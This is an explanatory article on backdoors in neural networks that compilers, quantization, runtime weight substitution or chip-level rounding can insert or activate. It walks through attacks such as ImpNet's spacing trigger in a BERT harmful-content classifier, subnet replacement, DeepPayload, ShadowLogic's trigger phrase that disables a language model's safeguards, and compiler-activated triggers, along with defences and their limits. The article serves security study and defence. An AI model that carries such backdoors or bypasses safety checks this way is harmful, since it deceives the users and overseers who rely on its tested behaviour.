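# Neural network backdoors added by compilers and hardware, and the case for provenance over the whole pipeline

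## From trained weights to a running program

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the arithmetic computes. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. It produces a file of weights and a description of the operations to perform with them, but few products run the model in that form. Engineers usually first convert the weights to a format that uses fewer bits. They then use a neural network compiler to translate the description into machine code, and load the result onto an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks fast, such as a graphics processor (GPU).

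A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Research on backdoors began with training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a company hired to train a network could return one that passes its customer's tests and misbehaves on demand. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a compiler can add a backdoor to a network that was clean after training. They concluded that users need provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of which inputs, tools and parties produced an artefact, for every step from the data to the hardware. How far that conclusion holds depends on what happens at each step, which a small model can illustrate.

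### One classifier, step by step

The model is the digit classifier from *BadNets*. It takes a 28×28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. Two of its layers are convolutional (they slide small grids of weights across the image) and two are fully connected (every output depends on every input). Based on the layer sizes, it has about 280,000 weights. It is right 99.5% of the time on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The steps follow the order of the pipeline diagram in *ImpNet*.

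Someone first collects images and labels, discards the bad ones, and splits the rest into a training set and a validation set kept back for testing. Training software then starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many passes through the training set to reduce mistakes. The finished file is a little over a megabyte at 32 bits per weight. The developer releases it with the description of the layers, and other people download it to use directly or to retrain for a related task.

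A cheap device may lack the memory or speed for 32-bit arithmetic, so whoever deploys the model often quantizes it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers cuts the classifier to about a quarter of its size. Engineers may also convert the model to another file format at this point. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists such conversions among the places where errors or malicious changes can enter.

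Compilation changes the model's form several times. Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture*, the developers' guide to an open-source compiler widely used in industry, describes the sequence. The compiler starts with a graph form, which represents the whole classifier as a chain of operations: convolve, pool, convolve, pool, multiply, multiply. At this level it computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input, removes operations whose results are unused, and fuses neighbouring operations into one. It then rewrites each operation in an operator form, a small program with explicit loops, memory reads and parallel threads. Both are intermediate representations, the forms a model takes inside the compiler between its description and machine code. Apache TVM's *Code Generation* covers the last stage, in which the compiler turns the operator programs into processor instructions or into kernels,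 the routines that a GPU executes. The compiler can also hand some operations to the chip vendor's ready-made libraries.

Compilation typically produces a single library file. Some toolchains keep the graph as a readable structure and compile only the operations it calls. Others compile everything ahead of time into one binary, which makes the original graph much harder to recover. According to the TVM guide, each transformation yields a functionally equivalent program or, when quantization is involved, an "approximately equivalent" one.

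A program called the runtime loads the library and the weights into memory and passes the classifier an image. The accelerator does the arithmetic and returns ten numbers. The model now exists in the contents of memory and the activity of a circuit, as well as in a file that somebody could inspect at leisure.

| Step | What exists afterwards | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Labelled images in a training set and a validation set | The developer, outside data suppliers, hired annotators |
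| Training | Trained weights | The developer, or a cloud company that trains for the developer |
| Release | Weights file and layer description | The developer and the site that hosts the download |
| Quantization | Smaller weights file, with the factors needed to interpret it | Whoever deploys the model, using someone else's tool |
| Compilation, graph form | The network as a graph of operations | The compiler's authors and outside contributors |
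| Compilation, operator form | One small program per operation | The same people, and authors of code for particular chips |
| Compilation, machine code | A library file for one kind of device | The same people, and the chip vendor's library authors |
| Loading | Code and weights in memory | The machine's owner, and the suppliers of its operating system and runtime |
| Execution | Intermediate values and an answer | The chip's designer and manufacturer; the user supplies the image |

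The right-hand column is untidy because running a tool is different from controlling what it does. A phone maker's engineer may run the command that compiles the classifier without having read a line of the compiler. Many users do not run the compiler at all, because applications that include a model normally ship it at least partly compiled, as Clifford and colleagues point out. The insertion point is the pipeline step at which an attacker acts, and the observation point is the artefact or running system that a defender examines. In the simplest case they coincide.

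### What counts as a backdoor, and how to measure one

The standard definitions tie backdoors to training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies them as poisoning, its term for attacks at the training stage, and describes models that misclassify any sample containing a particular pattern. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also calls backdoors training-time attacks. This is too narrow for a pipeline that keeps changing the model after training, so the definition given earlier doesn't specify when a backdoor is inserted. Nor does it restrict what form the trigger, the condition that activates a backdoor, can take. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, but it can also be the software or the chip that runs the model.

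Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works:

- Attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wants ÷ all triggered inputs.
- Loss of clean accuracy = accuracy of the honest model − accuracy of the backdoored model, both on ordinary inputs.

An attacker wants the attack success rate near 100% and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs near zero. Clifford and colleagues prefer this loss to the backdoored model's accuracy, which also depends on how well the model performed without the backdoor.

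The backdoor in the digit classifier is weight-based, meaning that it consists of changed weights. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, since that spot is dark in every ordinary image of the collection. They added copies of training images with the bright pixel and a false label, then trained the usual network on the mixture. In one series they tried all 90 ways of making the network misclassify one digit as another. The attack success rate was at least 99.9% each time, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points (in some cases it fell slightly). In a network trained to add one to the label of every triggered digit, they found that some of the small weight grids in the first layer had become detectors for the pixel. The customer's validation set has no image with a bright corner, so testing on it does not reveal the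 backdoor.

*BadNets* also sketches a simpler attack, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer then substitutes the attacker's answer. The paper rules this out because the customer dictates the architecture and the trainer may return only weights. A compiler has no such restriction, since it normally rewrites the graph. Clifford and colleagues modified one to add a pattern detector and a switch beside an otherwise untouched network. This is a weight-independent backdoor, which consists of added operations and leaves every weight unchanged, so comparing the weights before and after compilation will reveal no malicious change. An attacker can also write such logic into the model's design before training, as *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys.

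### Two facts about arithmetic

Two ordinary features of computer arithmetic make a running model's numbers differ from the released model's, even when no one has tampered with it. Attackers have learned to use both to hide their attacks.

In floating-point arithmetic the result of an addition depends on the order of the terms. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven reliable decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. Take three terms: 100,000,000, then −100,000,000, then 1. Adding from the left gives

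(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

Adding the last two terms first gives

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0.

The 1 vanishes in the second version because 32-bit numbers of that size are eight apart, so −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000.

Each of the classifier's ten outputs is a sum of 512 products, and the model's description doesn't specify the order in which to add them. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the GPU's circuits determine the order within their smallest multiply-and-add step, and software determines it at the levels above. The software's order varies because, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, vendor libraries hold many kernels for the same multiplication and select among them by chip and input shape. As a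 result, one device will typically repeat its own results, but two generations of chip may produce different ones.

Compilers can also change a model's numerical results. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a compiler replacing ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their floating-point results can differ because each constant and operation introduces rounding. The same group ran three image classifiers through three unmodified compilers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, and compared outputs on 100 random test images. The largest deviation in each case was roughly between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and no predicted label changed. This is reassuring for random images, but it is little evidence of safety when someone has prepared an image or a model so that a deviation of 10⁻⁶ changes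 the label.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found the same pattern on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They ran one image classifier with identical weights on one processor and switched only the software back end. All 1,000 test images produced different output numbers, agreeing on average in the first 15 of 23 fraction bits, and all 1,000 kept their labels. After they quantized the model to 8 bits, the outputs matched byte for byte across both back ends and four devices. Integer addition is exact as long as the running total fits in the space provided, so the order stops mattering. (On some older Intel-type processors the total does not always fit, and there the agreement can break.)

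Quantization also loses precision because it rounds the weights. In the simplest scheme, the software picks a scale *s* for a group of weights, divides each weight by *s*, and rounds to the nearest integer. It later multiplies the integer by *s* to get back an approximate weight. Suppose the group is 0.635, −0.218 and 0.043. Signed 8-bit integers go up to 127, so a scale of 0.635 ÷ 127 = 0.005 maps the largest weight to 127.

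| Original weight | Divided by 0.005 | Stored integer | Weight in use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 127 | 0.635 | 0 |
| −0.218 | −43.6 | −44 | −0.220 | −0.002 |
| 0.043 | 8.6 | 9 | 0.045 | +0.002 |

A more general version adds a fixed offset, the zero point, for groups of weights that do not centre on zero. Either way, no weight within the range moves by more than half the scale, here 0.0025. Nobody can recover the original weight from the stored integer, because every weight between 0.0425 and 0.0475 is stored as 9. Whoever chooses the original weights can therefore vary them within such intervals without changing the stored integers, and can partly control whether quantization raises or lowers each weight.

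### What the usual defences inspect

Each of the usual defences against backdoors assumes that some part of the pipeline can be trusted. Sorting the defences by what they inspect is the easiest way to see which part.

Some defenses inspect the training data for examples that stand out from the rest, often by clustering the network's internal responses to them, and remove the suspicious ones before the final training run. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data than a small one. These defenses assume that clean data will produce a clean program, which is true only if training, quantization, compilation and hardware add no backdoor of their own.

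Other defences change the training process. For example, a defender can split the data into parts, train a model on each and have the models vote, which limits the effect of a few bad examples. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about a third work during training. These require the defender to run the training, and they offer no protection once the weights leave the defender's control. NIST calls robustness a critical open problem when a supplier might control the training code.

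Defences that inspect the weights suit someone who has downloaded a finished model. One method trains a separate classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which requires first training thousands of sample networks of both kinds. Another prunes or retrains the suspect model to try to remove any backdoor. These defences rely on the final program using the same weights at the same precision, with the operations given in the model's description. They don't work against the pattern detector that Clifford and colleagues added during compilation, because it is not in the weights being inspected.

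Testers can also examine the model's outputs. Ordinary validation does this crudely. Trigger reconstruction goes further by searching for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards one label, and it treats finding one as a sign of a backdoor. The original methods assume that the trigger stays in a fixed place, and they work only if it is simple enough for the search to find. Testers also usually run the released model on their own machines, so they must assume that the deployed copy, built with a different compiler and running on a different chip, would give the same outputs.

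The remaining approach is to put a filter in front of the running model. The filter can blur or compress each image, or compare the model's answers to several altered copies, on the assumption that a trigger will not survive the changes. Of the five approaches, this one assumes the least about the later steps because it works with the program that is actually running, though the filter itself must run on trustworthy software. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists delay and false alarms among the drawbacks of such filtering. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that random noise or image compression could disable their trigger, but expect that an attacker could design a more robust one.

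These methods are weaker than their reputation suggests, even against the kind of attack they were designed for. Nearly three quarters of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues rely on tests with MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. When the reviewers reran a selection on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift, a method that works before training, held attack success to about 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or ruined the model. All five attacks in those trials were inserted through the training data, where the defenders expected them.

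## Backdoors added by a compromised compiler

Programmers knew long before neural network compilers existed that a compiler can add instructions its user never wrote. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) described two malicious changes to a C compiler. The first makes the compiler detect the source code of the Unix login program and add a few instructions to the compiled program, so that it also accepts a password of Thompson's choosing. Anybody who read the compiler's source would soon notice this change. But the C compiler is itself written in C, and engineers build each new version by running the old one on the new source. The second change makes the compiler detect its own source and insert both changes into the new version. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source, and the altered compiler would still put them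 into each new version it built.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a tool they cannot trust. He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that a backdoor is harder to detect at lower levels.

The attack takes very little code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) demonstrates it on a simulated 1970s Unix machine using Thompson's original code, which is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The altered compiler is 12,918 bytes long, compared with 10,724 for the unaltered one. In the 1970s the altered compiler reached one other group at Bell Labs, who noticed something wrong only because a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The post repeats the attack in the modern Go compiler and mentions that building a compiler's source with a second,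 independent compiler can expose the attack.

A neural network compiler can likewise insert a backdoor after people have reviewed the model. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the group behind ImpNet, explicitly compares this to Thompson's attack. The malicious compiler has to detect whether a model handles images or text, then add a trigger that works for any model of that type. This is harder than Thompson's task in one respect, because he knew which program he wanted to alter, whereas someone who tampers with a public compiler may not know which models people will compile. Making a model answer "class 17", for example, is useful only if the attacker knows what class 17 stands for.

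ImpNet also lacks the self-copying part of Thompson's attack. TVM, the compiler that Clifford and colleagues modified, does not compile itself, so the code that adds the backdoor stays in the compiler's source. A patient reader could find it, unless the attacker distributes the compiler only as a binary.

### Changing the weights

Users give a neural network compiler a layer description and a set of weights, and they expect it to rewrite both. A malicious compiler can therefore plant a weight-based backdoor as well as a weight-independent one. Uncompromised compilers also change weights, for instance when they quantize them or multiply them by a fixed scaling factor in advance, so the numbers in a compiled file often differ from the released ones. A mismatch alone doesn't prove that the compiler added a backdoor.

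The original abstract of the ImpNet paper, reproduced in Schneier's *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (2022), used weight changes during compilation as its example. But the experiments that Clifford and colleagues later published only add operations, and the evidence for changing weights comes from attacks at a later step. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) altered models already on the user's machine.

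Subnet replacement exploits the spare capacity of large networks. An image classifier processes a picture through many parallel channels. The attacker overwrites one narrow path through the network, often a single channel wide, with a tiny network trained in advance. The tiny network outputs a value near zero on ordinary images and a large value when the trigger is present, and that value feeds directly into the score for the attacker's chosen class. The rest of the network works almost as before. The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the values of the victim's weights, so one prepared replacement works on every model of that design. A compiler has access to both the architecture and the weights, which is more than this attack requires.

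Qi and colleagues ran the attack ten times for each network and collection of images. These are the median results:

| Network | Images | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
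| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The attack works every time, but the resulting loss of accuracy varies widely. VGG-16 is a wide network, so losing one channel barely affects it. MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones, loses 13 points, which anyone who tested the deployed copy would notice. The attack is therefore easiest to detect on the small models that people tend to run on their own devices.

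An attacker can deliver the new weights by overwriting the model file, but a simple integrity check would reveal the change. Qi and colleagues also showed, on Windows and Linux, that malicious software can intercept the request to load the file and substitute the weights on their way into memory. The file on disk stays intact, so it passes the check. Defences that examine the training data or the released model are applied before the weights are changed, so they can't detect the attack. Two standard ones, trigger reconstruction and pruning, failed even when the researchers applied them to the altered model. Some input filters worked against a fixed patch, but they reduced speed and accuracy.

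### Adding operations to a finished model

Adding operations avoids the loss of capacity, because the original network stays intact. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) did this to models already compiled for mobile phones. They recovered the graph from the compiled file, attached a small trigger detector and a selector that picks between the model's own answer and the attacker's, and rebuilt the file. They did not need the training data or any knowledge of what the model was for.

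The detector is itself a neural network, with about 30,000 weights, and it looks for a physical object in the camera's view. To test it, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take photographs with and without three such objects. With a warning icon on a phone screen as the trigger, the detector recognised 89.3% of the photographs that contained it, which is the attack success rate as defined earlier. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy, which also counts the clean photographs that it correctly ignored. The attack success rate was 73.2% for a face mask and 58.1% for a handwritten letter. The added operations took less than two milliseconds. They lowered the accuracy of five well-known classifiers by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points, because the detector sometimes mistook an ordinary picture for a triggered one.

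Li and colleagues then tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained a model, and 54 of them still ran normally with the altered model inside. One was a payment app with over 100 million downloads. A traffic-sign app classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, flagged none of the 54, as one would expect, because those programs examine program code and the attack doesn't change it. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that refuse to run after someone has repackaged them. The experiment shows how easily an attacker can prepare a backdoored copy of an app, but the researchers did not try to get the copies onto other people's phones.

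An attacker can also add the operations to the graph before an uncompromised compiler processes it. The security company HiddenLayer converted an image model with such a backdoor to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference, and the backdoor still worked. *ShadowLogic* extends the method to language models, where a trigger phrase switches off the safeguards against harmful answers.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset every weight in two backdoored networks and retrained them on clean images. The attack success rate fell below 2% for the backdoor in the weights but stayed at 96.2% for the one in the graph. A malicious compiler can put back either kind, because the user has to compile the model again after retraining it.

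### ImpNet

Clifford and colleagues released ImpNet in 2022 and published it in 2024. They consider three ways an attacker could reach a victim. First, the user might download a model someone else has compiled. They concede that any other backdoor could be distributed this way just as easily, but argue that ImpNet is harder to detect, can survive retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy. Second, the user might install a compiler as a binary, or send the model to a company's compilation service, without checking the code. Third, the attacker might contribute something useful to an open-source compiler, such as support for a new chip, and hide the backdoor code in it. The success of this approach depends on whether the maintainers read every line or only test that the contribution works.

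The trigger is a pattern of repetition. Take an input of *N* elements, x(1) to x(N), which can be the words of a text. The attacker chooses a mask of *M* zeros and ones, s(1) to s(M), much shorter than the input. The backdoor activates if there is some value *A* and some shift Δ such that, for every *i* from 1 to *M*,

x(i + Δ) = A where s(i) = 1, and x(i + Δ) ≠ A where s(i) = 0.

Suppose the mask is 1 0 0 1 0 1. The words "and he slept and ate and" match it, with "and" as *A*. The words "or stay here or leave or" also match, because *A* can be any value that appears in the right places and nowhere else in the stretch. Filtering out one suspicious word therefore doesn't help. The pattern can also start anywhere in the input.

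In the text demonstration, the compiled model is a BERT-based classifier that flags harmful content. It labels a violent passage harmless when the word "and" appears at the right distances. The attacker can also use invisible characters, which can turn any existing text into a trigger, but a defender can look for odd characters. For images, the trigger is a pattern covering a 10×10-pixel patch in a low-contrast area. In each colour channel, every pixel in the patch either equals a common value or differs from it by a single step, which is too little for a person to see. With the patch in place, the image classifier labels a tabby cat as a lion.

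The compiler adds a detector for this condition beside the original network. Let *d* be 1 if the detector finds the pattern and 0 if it does not, *f(x)* the honest model's output and *t* the output that the attacker wants. The program then returns

(1 − d) × f(x) + d × t.

When *d* is 0, this is exactly *f(x)*. For both images and text, Clifford and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100%, no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and a negligible effect on running time. These figures are to be expected, because the backdoor uses an exact test that ordinary inputs never pass. DeepPayload's learned detector sometimes misses its trigger and sometimes fires without it, but a sticker in front of a camera can set it off. ImpNet needs exact values, so the attacker must be able to supply the image file or the text itself.

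Clifford and colleagues judge that someone who knows the precise attack could find the backdoor by inspecting the compiled program, but that finding it this way is intractable in general. They compiled a BERT model into a single binary, the mode in which the original graph is hardest to recover, and examined it with Ghidra, which translates machine code into more readable code. The top level of the program looked the same as in a clean copy. One function it called had about 600 lines added to its original 12,000, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Three extra functions had names that partly revealed their purpose, but an attacker who distributes the binary can remove names, and 114 functions in the tested file already had none.

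That judgement rests on one binary and on people who knew where to look, but other evidence supports it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that only 37% of professional reviewers in a study by Langford and colleagues noticed a branch added to a model. Machine code is harder to read than a model description.

The reported results come from inserting the backdoor in the graph, so they do not show that an attacker who contributes code for a new chip could succeed. The compiler uses such code after it has turned the graph into operator programs, and the attacker would have to insert the backdoor at that level. Clifford and colleagues designed an operator-level version that relied on timing to evade automatic analysis of the code, but it did not work because TVM turned the parallel loops it needed into serial ones.

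### How hard the triggers are to guess

Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that a tester who can only feed the model inputs and watch its outputs will not find the backdoor. They claim that the trigger should never appear by chance in test data, and that a defender who knows the style of trigger should be unable to find the right one by trying every possibility. They measure this difficulty in bits of entropy, where *b* bits correspond to 2<sup>*b*</sup> equally likely possibilities.

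For the text trigger, they assume that the defender knows how many times "and" occurs, *Q*, and the largest distance between one occurrence and the next, *K*. If every distance from 1 to *K* is equally likely, the number of possibilities is *K* to the power *Q*. In the demonstration *K* is 9 and *Q* is 7:

9⁷ = 4,782,969, and log₂(4,782,969) = 7 × log₂ 9 ≈ 22.2 bits.

This number is small enough for a defender to try every spacing. They could take a text that the model reliably flags as harmful, rewrite it with each possible spacing and check whether the label changes. At 1,000 texts a second, the whole search would take 80 minutes. The formula may overcount, because seven words have only six gaps between them. That would leave 9⁶, or 531,441, spacings, and the search would take nine minutes.

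Each colour value in the image patch either equals the common value or does not, which gives one bit:

10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

At a billion images a second, trying them all would take more than 10⁷³ years.

The image trigger therefore supports both claims, but the text trigger supports only one. Clifford and colleagues searched the whole of Wikipedia for the text pattern and found no match, which is good evidence that ordinary testing will not set it off, but not that it would withstand a deliberate search by someone who knows the style. They write that 22 bits will "fend off a casual defender", yet the paper's introduction and the group's 2024 poster do not separate the two cases and describe the entropy as too high to search. An attacker could lengthen the text pattern to 26 occurrences of "and", which by the same formula would give about 82 bits and make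 a search impractical, but that many carefully spaced "and"s would make the text conspicuous.

### Defences against ImpNet

The most promising defence that Clifford and colleagues consider is to run the model twice on each input, once as it is and once with slight random noise. The noise destroys the exact pattern that triggers the backdoor, so a triggered image gets the attacker's answer in the run without noise and the model's normal answer in the other. A large difference between the two answers reveals the backdoor. This doubles either the time or the hardware needed for each answer. The two runs must also stay completely separate, because if the user compiles them together for efficiency, the compiler can add the backdoor to the combined program. An attacker could also build enough redundancy into the trigger for it to survive the noise. The 300 bits of the image pattern leave plenty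 of room for this, although nobody has demonstrated it.

Adding noise to every input and running the model once takes less compute. The noise removes the trigger but doesn't reveal that there was one, and it makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Reading the compiler's source code can reveal the backdoor, but only if the attacker contributed it to an open compiler. It doesn't help users of a proprietary binary or a precompiled model. Automatic tools for checking source code look for mistakes such as writing past the end of a memory block, and ImpNet contains no such mistakes. Its code works as its author intended but adds behavior that users didn't ask for. Finding the backdoor requires someone to read the code line by line, which Clifford and colleagues say rarely happens now that compilers have become so complex.

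Metamorphic testing looks for compiler bugs by altering a model in ways that should not affect its answers, compiling both versions and comparing their outputs. It fails against ImpNet because the test inputs do not contain the trigger and a malicious compiler adds the same backdoor to both versions, so the outputs agree whether or not the backdoor is there. Clifford and colleagues argue that monitoring the values inside the running model would also fail. The backdoor could scramble each layer's output whenever it detects the trigger, so that the monitor would flag the input only as unfamiliar.

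Another defense is to compile each layer separately and join the pieces afterwards. No single compilation then has access to both the model's input and its final output, so the compiler can't connect them directly. An attacker can get around this by making each compiled layer that detects the trigger copy it to an unimportant part of its output, where the next layer's detector will find it. Using a different compiler for each layer would stop this unless the attacker controlled them all. However, each additional compiler is another program that someone might compromise, and a single compromised compiler at the first layer could still corrupt the results of every later layer.

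Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify, and they ask compiler teams to watch their source code closely, even if this means supporting fewer chips. They accept that these measures may make models slower. Mathematically verified compilers would be a stronger defence, though they note that even a correct optimisation can undo a security guarantee in the source code.

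### Attacks on build tools in practice

ImpNet works only if somebody can tamper with a compiler or with the material that goes into a build. Such tampering is well documented in ordinary software. In 2009, for example, a virus spread through Delphi, a programming tool for Windows (jpluimers, 2016, *Ken Thompson*).

In December 2022, an attack reached users of PyTorch, software that many developers use to build and train neural networks. PyTorch announced that someone had uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch's own index had a component with the same name, its copy of Triton, a compiler for GPU code. The installation tool gave priority to the public index, so anyone who used it to install the Linux test version of PyTorch between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package instead. The package collected system details, access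 keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and sent them to an outside server. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022), a security company.

Clifford and colleagues cite this case as evidence that their threat is real, and note that people downloaded PyTorch over 15 million times in a month. But the comparison is limited. The stable releases were unaffected, and the malicious program ran only if the user's code loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's account describes data theft and mentions no change to any model. Still, a stranger replaced a standard machine learning compiler for five days.

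The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, resembles the ImpNet paper's scenario of a malicious contributor. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that two official releases contained hidden code. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the line that triggered it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies from which distributors build their software. During the build, a script checked whether it was running on the right kind of Linux system and as part of a distributor's packaging process. If so, it changed the build instructions, and the resulting library interfered with the login checks of remote-access servers. Freund thought the person who committed the files was probably directly involved, because the same person had discussed supposed fixes for the errors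 the code caused on several mailing lists.

The line that started the attack was not in the repository, so reading all the source there would not have revealed it. But the attack was clumsy. It slowed logins from 0.3 seconds to 0.8 and caused errors in a memory-checking tool, which led Freund to look for the cause before most distributions had adopted the releases. The altered compiler at Bell Labs was also discovered through a side effect, because it kept growing in size. ImpNet adds so little to a model's running time that a defender could not count on a similar clue.

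These incidents show that outsiders can get into the build process of widely used software. They provide less evidence about whether an attacker would use that access to put a backdoor in a neural network. Someone who controls a program on a developer's machine can steal passwords straight away, as the torchtriton package did. A backdoor in a model makes more sense when the attacker wants to influence a particular decision, such as whether a camera recognises a face, on devices that receive only the compiled model.

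The nearest thing to a reported case comes from automatic scans of public models. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a scan by the security company Protect AI, which examined 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 problems in 51,700 models. Most of these problems are unrelated to compilers. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists a check for backdoors in the model's graph alongside other kinds of findings, such as files that run suspicious code when loaded. The survey is inconsistent about what the graph findings mean. In one place it calls them suspicious and notes that no public analysis has shown that the dormant branches can be triggered, but in another it describes them as the first confirmed insertions by compilers or export tools.

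A scan of a finished file can find an unusual branch, but it can't show which tool put it there or whether anyone meant harm. Odd structures also arise by accident. The same survey mentions 269 public models that leaked data between users because their designers had misused one operation. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, a scan result from July 2026, marks a model under Nvidia's name as "Suspicious" for a backdoor in its graph, without evidence of an attack. None of these reports establishes that a compiler added a working backdoor to a neural network in use.

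## Models that change behaviour under an honest compiler or on a particular chip

ImpNet needs a malicious compiler, and subnet replacement needs malicious software on the user's machine, but a model supplier can attack without either. The supplier publishes weights that give correct answers in the form people test, but wrong ones after an unmodified compiler has translated the model or when a particular chip runs it. Nobody tampers with anything after release, and the weights file stays identical to the one testers approved. Because of rounding, two legitimate ways of running the same weights produce numbers that differ in the last few digits, and the supplier chooses weights for which those differences change the answer.

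### Three kinds of equivalence

Compiler developers describe a compiled model as equivalent to the original. Chen and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "equivalent". Let M(x) be the scores the original model gives each class for an input x, and let C(x) be the compiled model's scores. Each model's predicted label is the class with the highest score.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input.
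- Decision equivalence: M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence: M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every input in a finite test set.

Users mostly care about decision equivalence, but nobody can establish it by testing. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible images. Developers therefore test a sample, and the earlier test of three unmodified compilers on 100 random images established only observable decision equivalence.

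This is usually good enough for ordinary inputs. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) cites a comparison of 75 platforms by Schlögl and colleagues, who found that numerical deviations rarely change a label on natural inputs. But an attacker needs only one input that the sample missed.

### How a millionth can change the answer

Engineers call a classifier's raw scores logits. Suppose the digit classifier reads two images, and in both cases the compiled version's logit for "1" comes out a millionth higher than the original's. These numbers are invented:

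| Image | Version | Logit for "7" | Logit for "1" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Original | 9.2000000 | 3.1000000 | 7 |
| Clear | Compiled | 9.2000000 | 3.1000010 | 7 |
| Near-tie | Original | 2.3104125 | 2.3104120 | 7 |
| Near-tie | Compiled | 2.3104125 | 2.3104130 | 1 |

The change does not affect the label on the clear image, where "7" leads by 6.1, but it flips the label on the other image, where "7" leads by only half a millionth. More generally, if compilation moves each logit by at most δ, the leader can fall by δ and the runner-up can rise by δ, so the label can change only if the lead is no more than 2δ. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) added up the terms of a simple linear classifier in every possible order and similarly found that reordering could not change the class of any point far enough from the boundary between the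 two classes. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction between clear and borderline cases for models that interpret medical images.

An attacker can get around this limit by choosing weights that make the top two logits nearly equal for a particular input. The attacker can also choose weights that amplify the difference inside the network, so that by the time it reaches the logits it can change which one is highest even when the gap between them is large.

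Nonlinear layers make the enlargement possible. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a value inside the network is 0.5000004 in the original model and 0.5000010 in the compiled one. The next layer subtracts 0.5000007, leaving −0.0000003 and 0.0000003, which ReLU turns into 0 and 0.0000003. If later layers multiply the result by ten million, the original model has 0 and the compiled model has 3. An ordinary image might produce 0.2 at the same place. Subtracting 0.5000007 leaves about −0.3 in both models, which ReLU turns into 0, so the rest of the network works as usual. Without ReLU, the later layers would multiply that −0.3 by ten million and ruin the model's normal answers.

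### A backdoor that compilation switches on

Chen and colleagues used this principle to build image classifiers in which a trigger has no effect until someone compiles the model. The trigger, an 8×8-pixel patch in the corner of the image, pushes a value inside the network close to a threshold. The value crosses the threshold only in the compiled model, because that model rounds numbers slightly differently.

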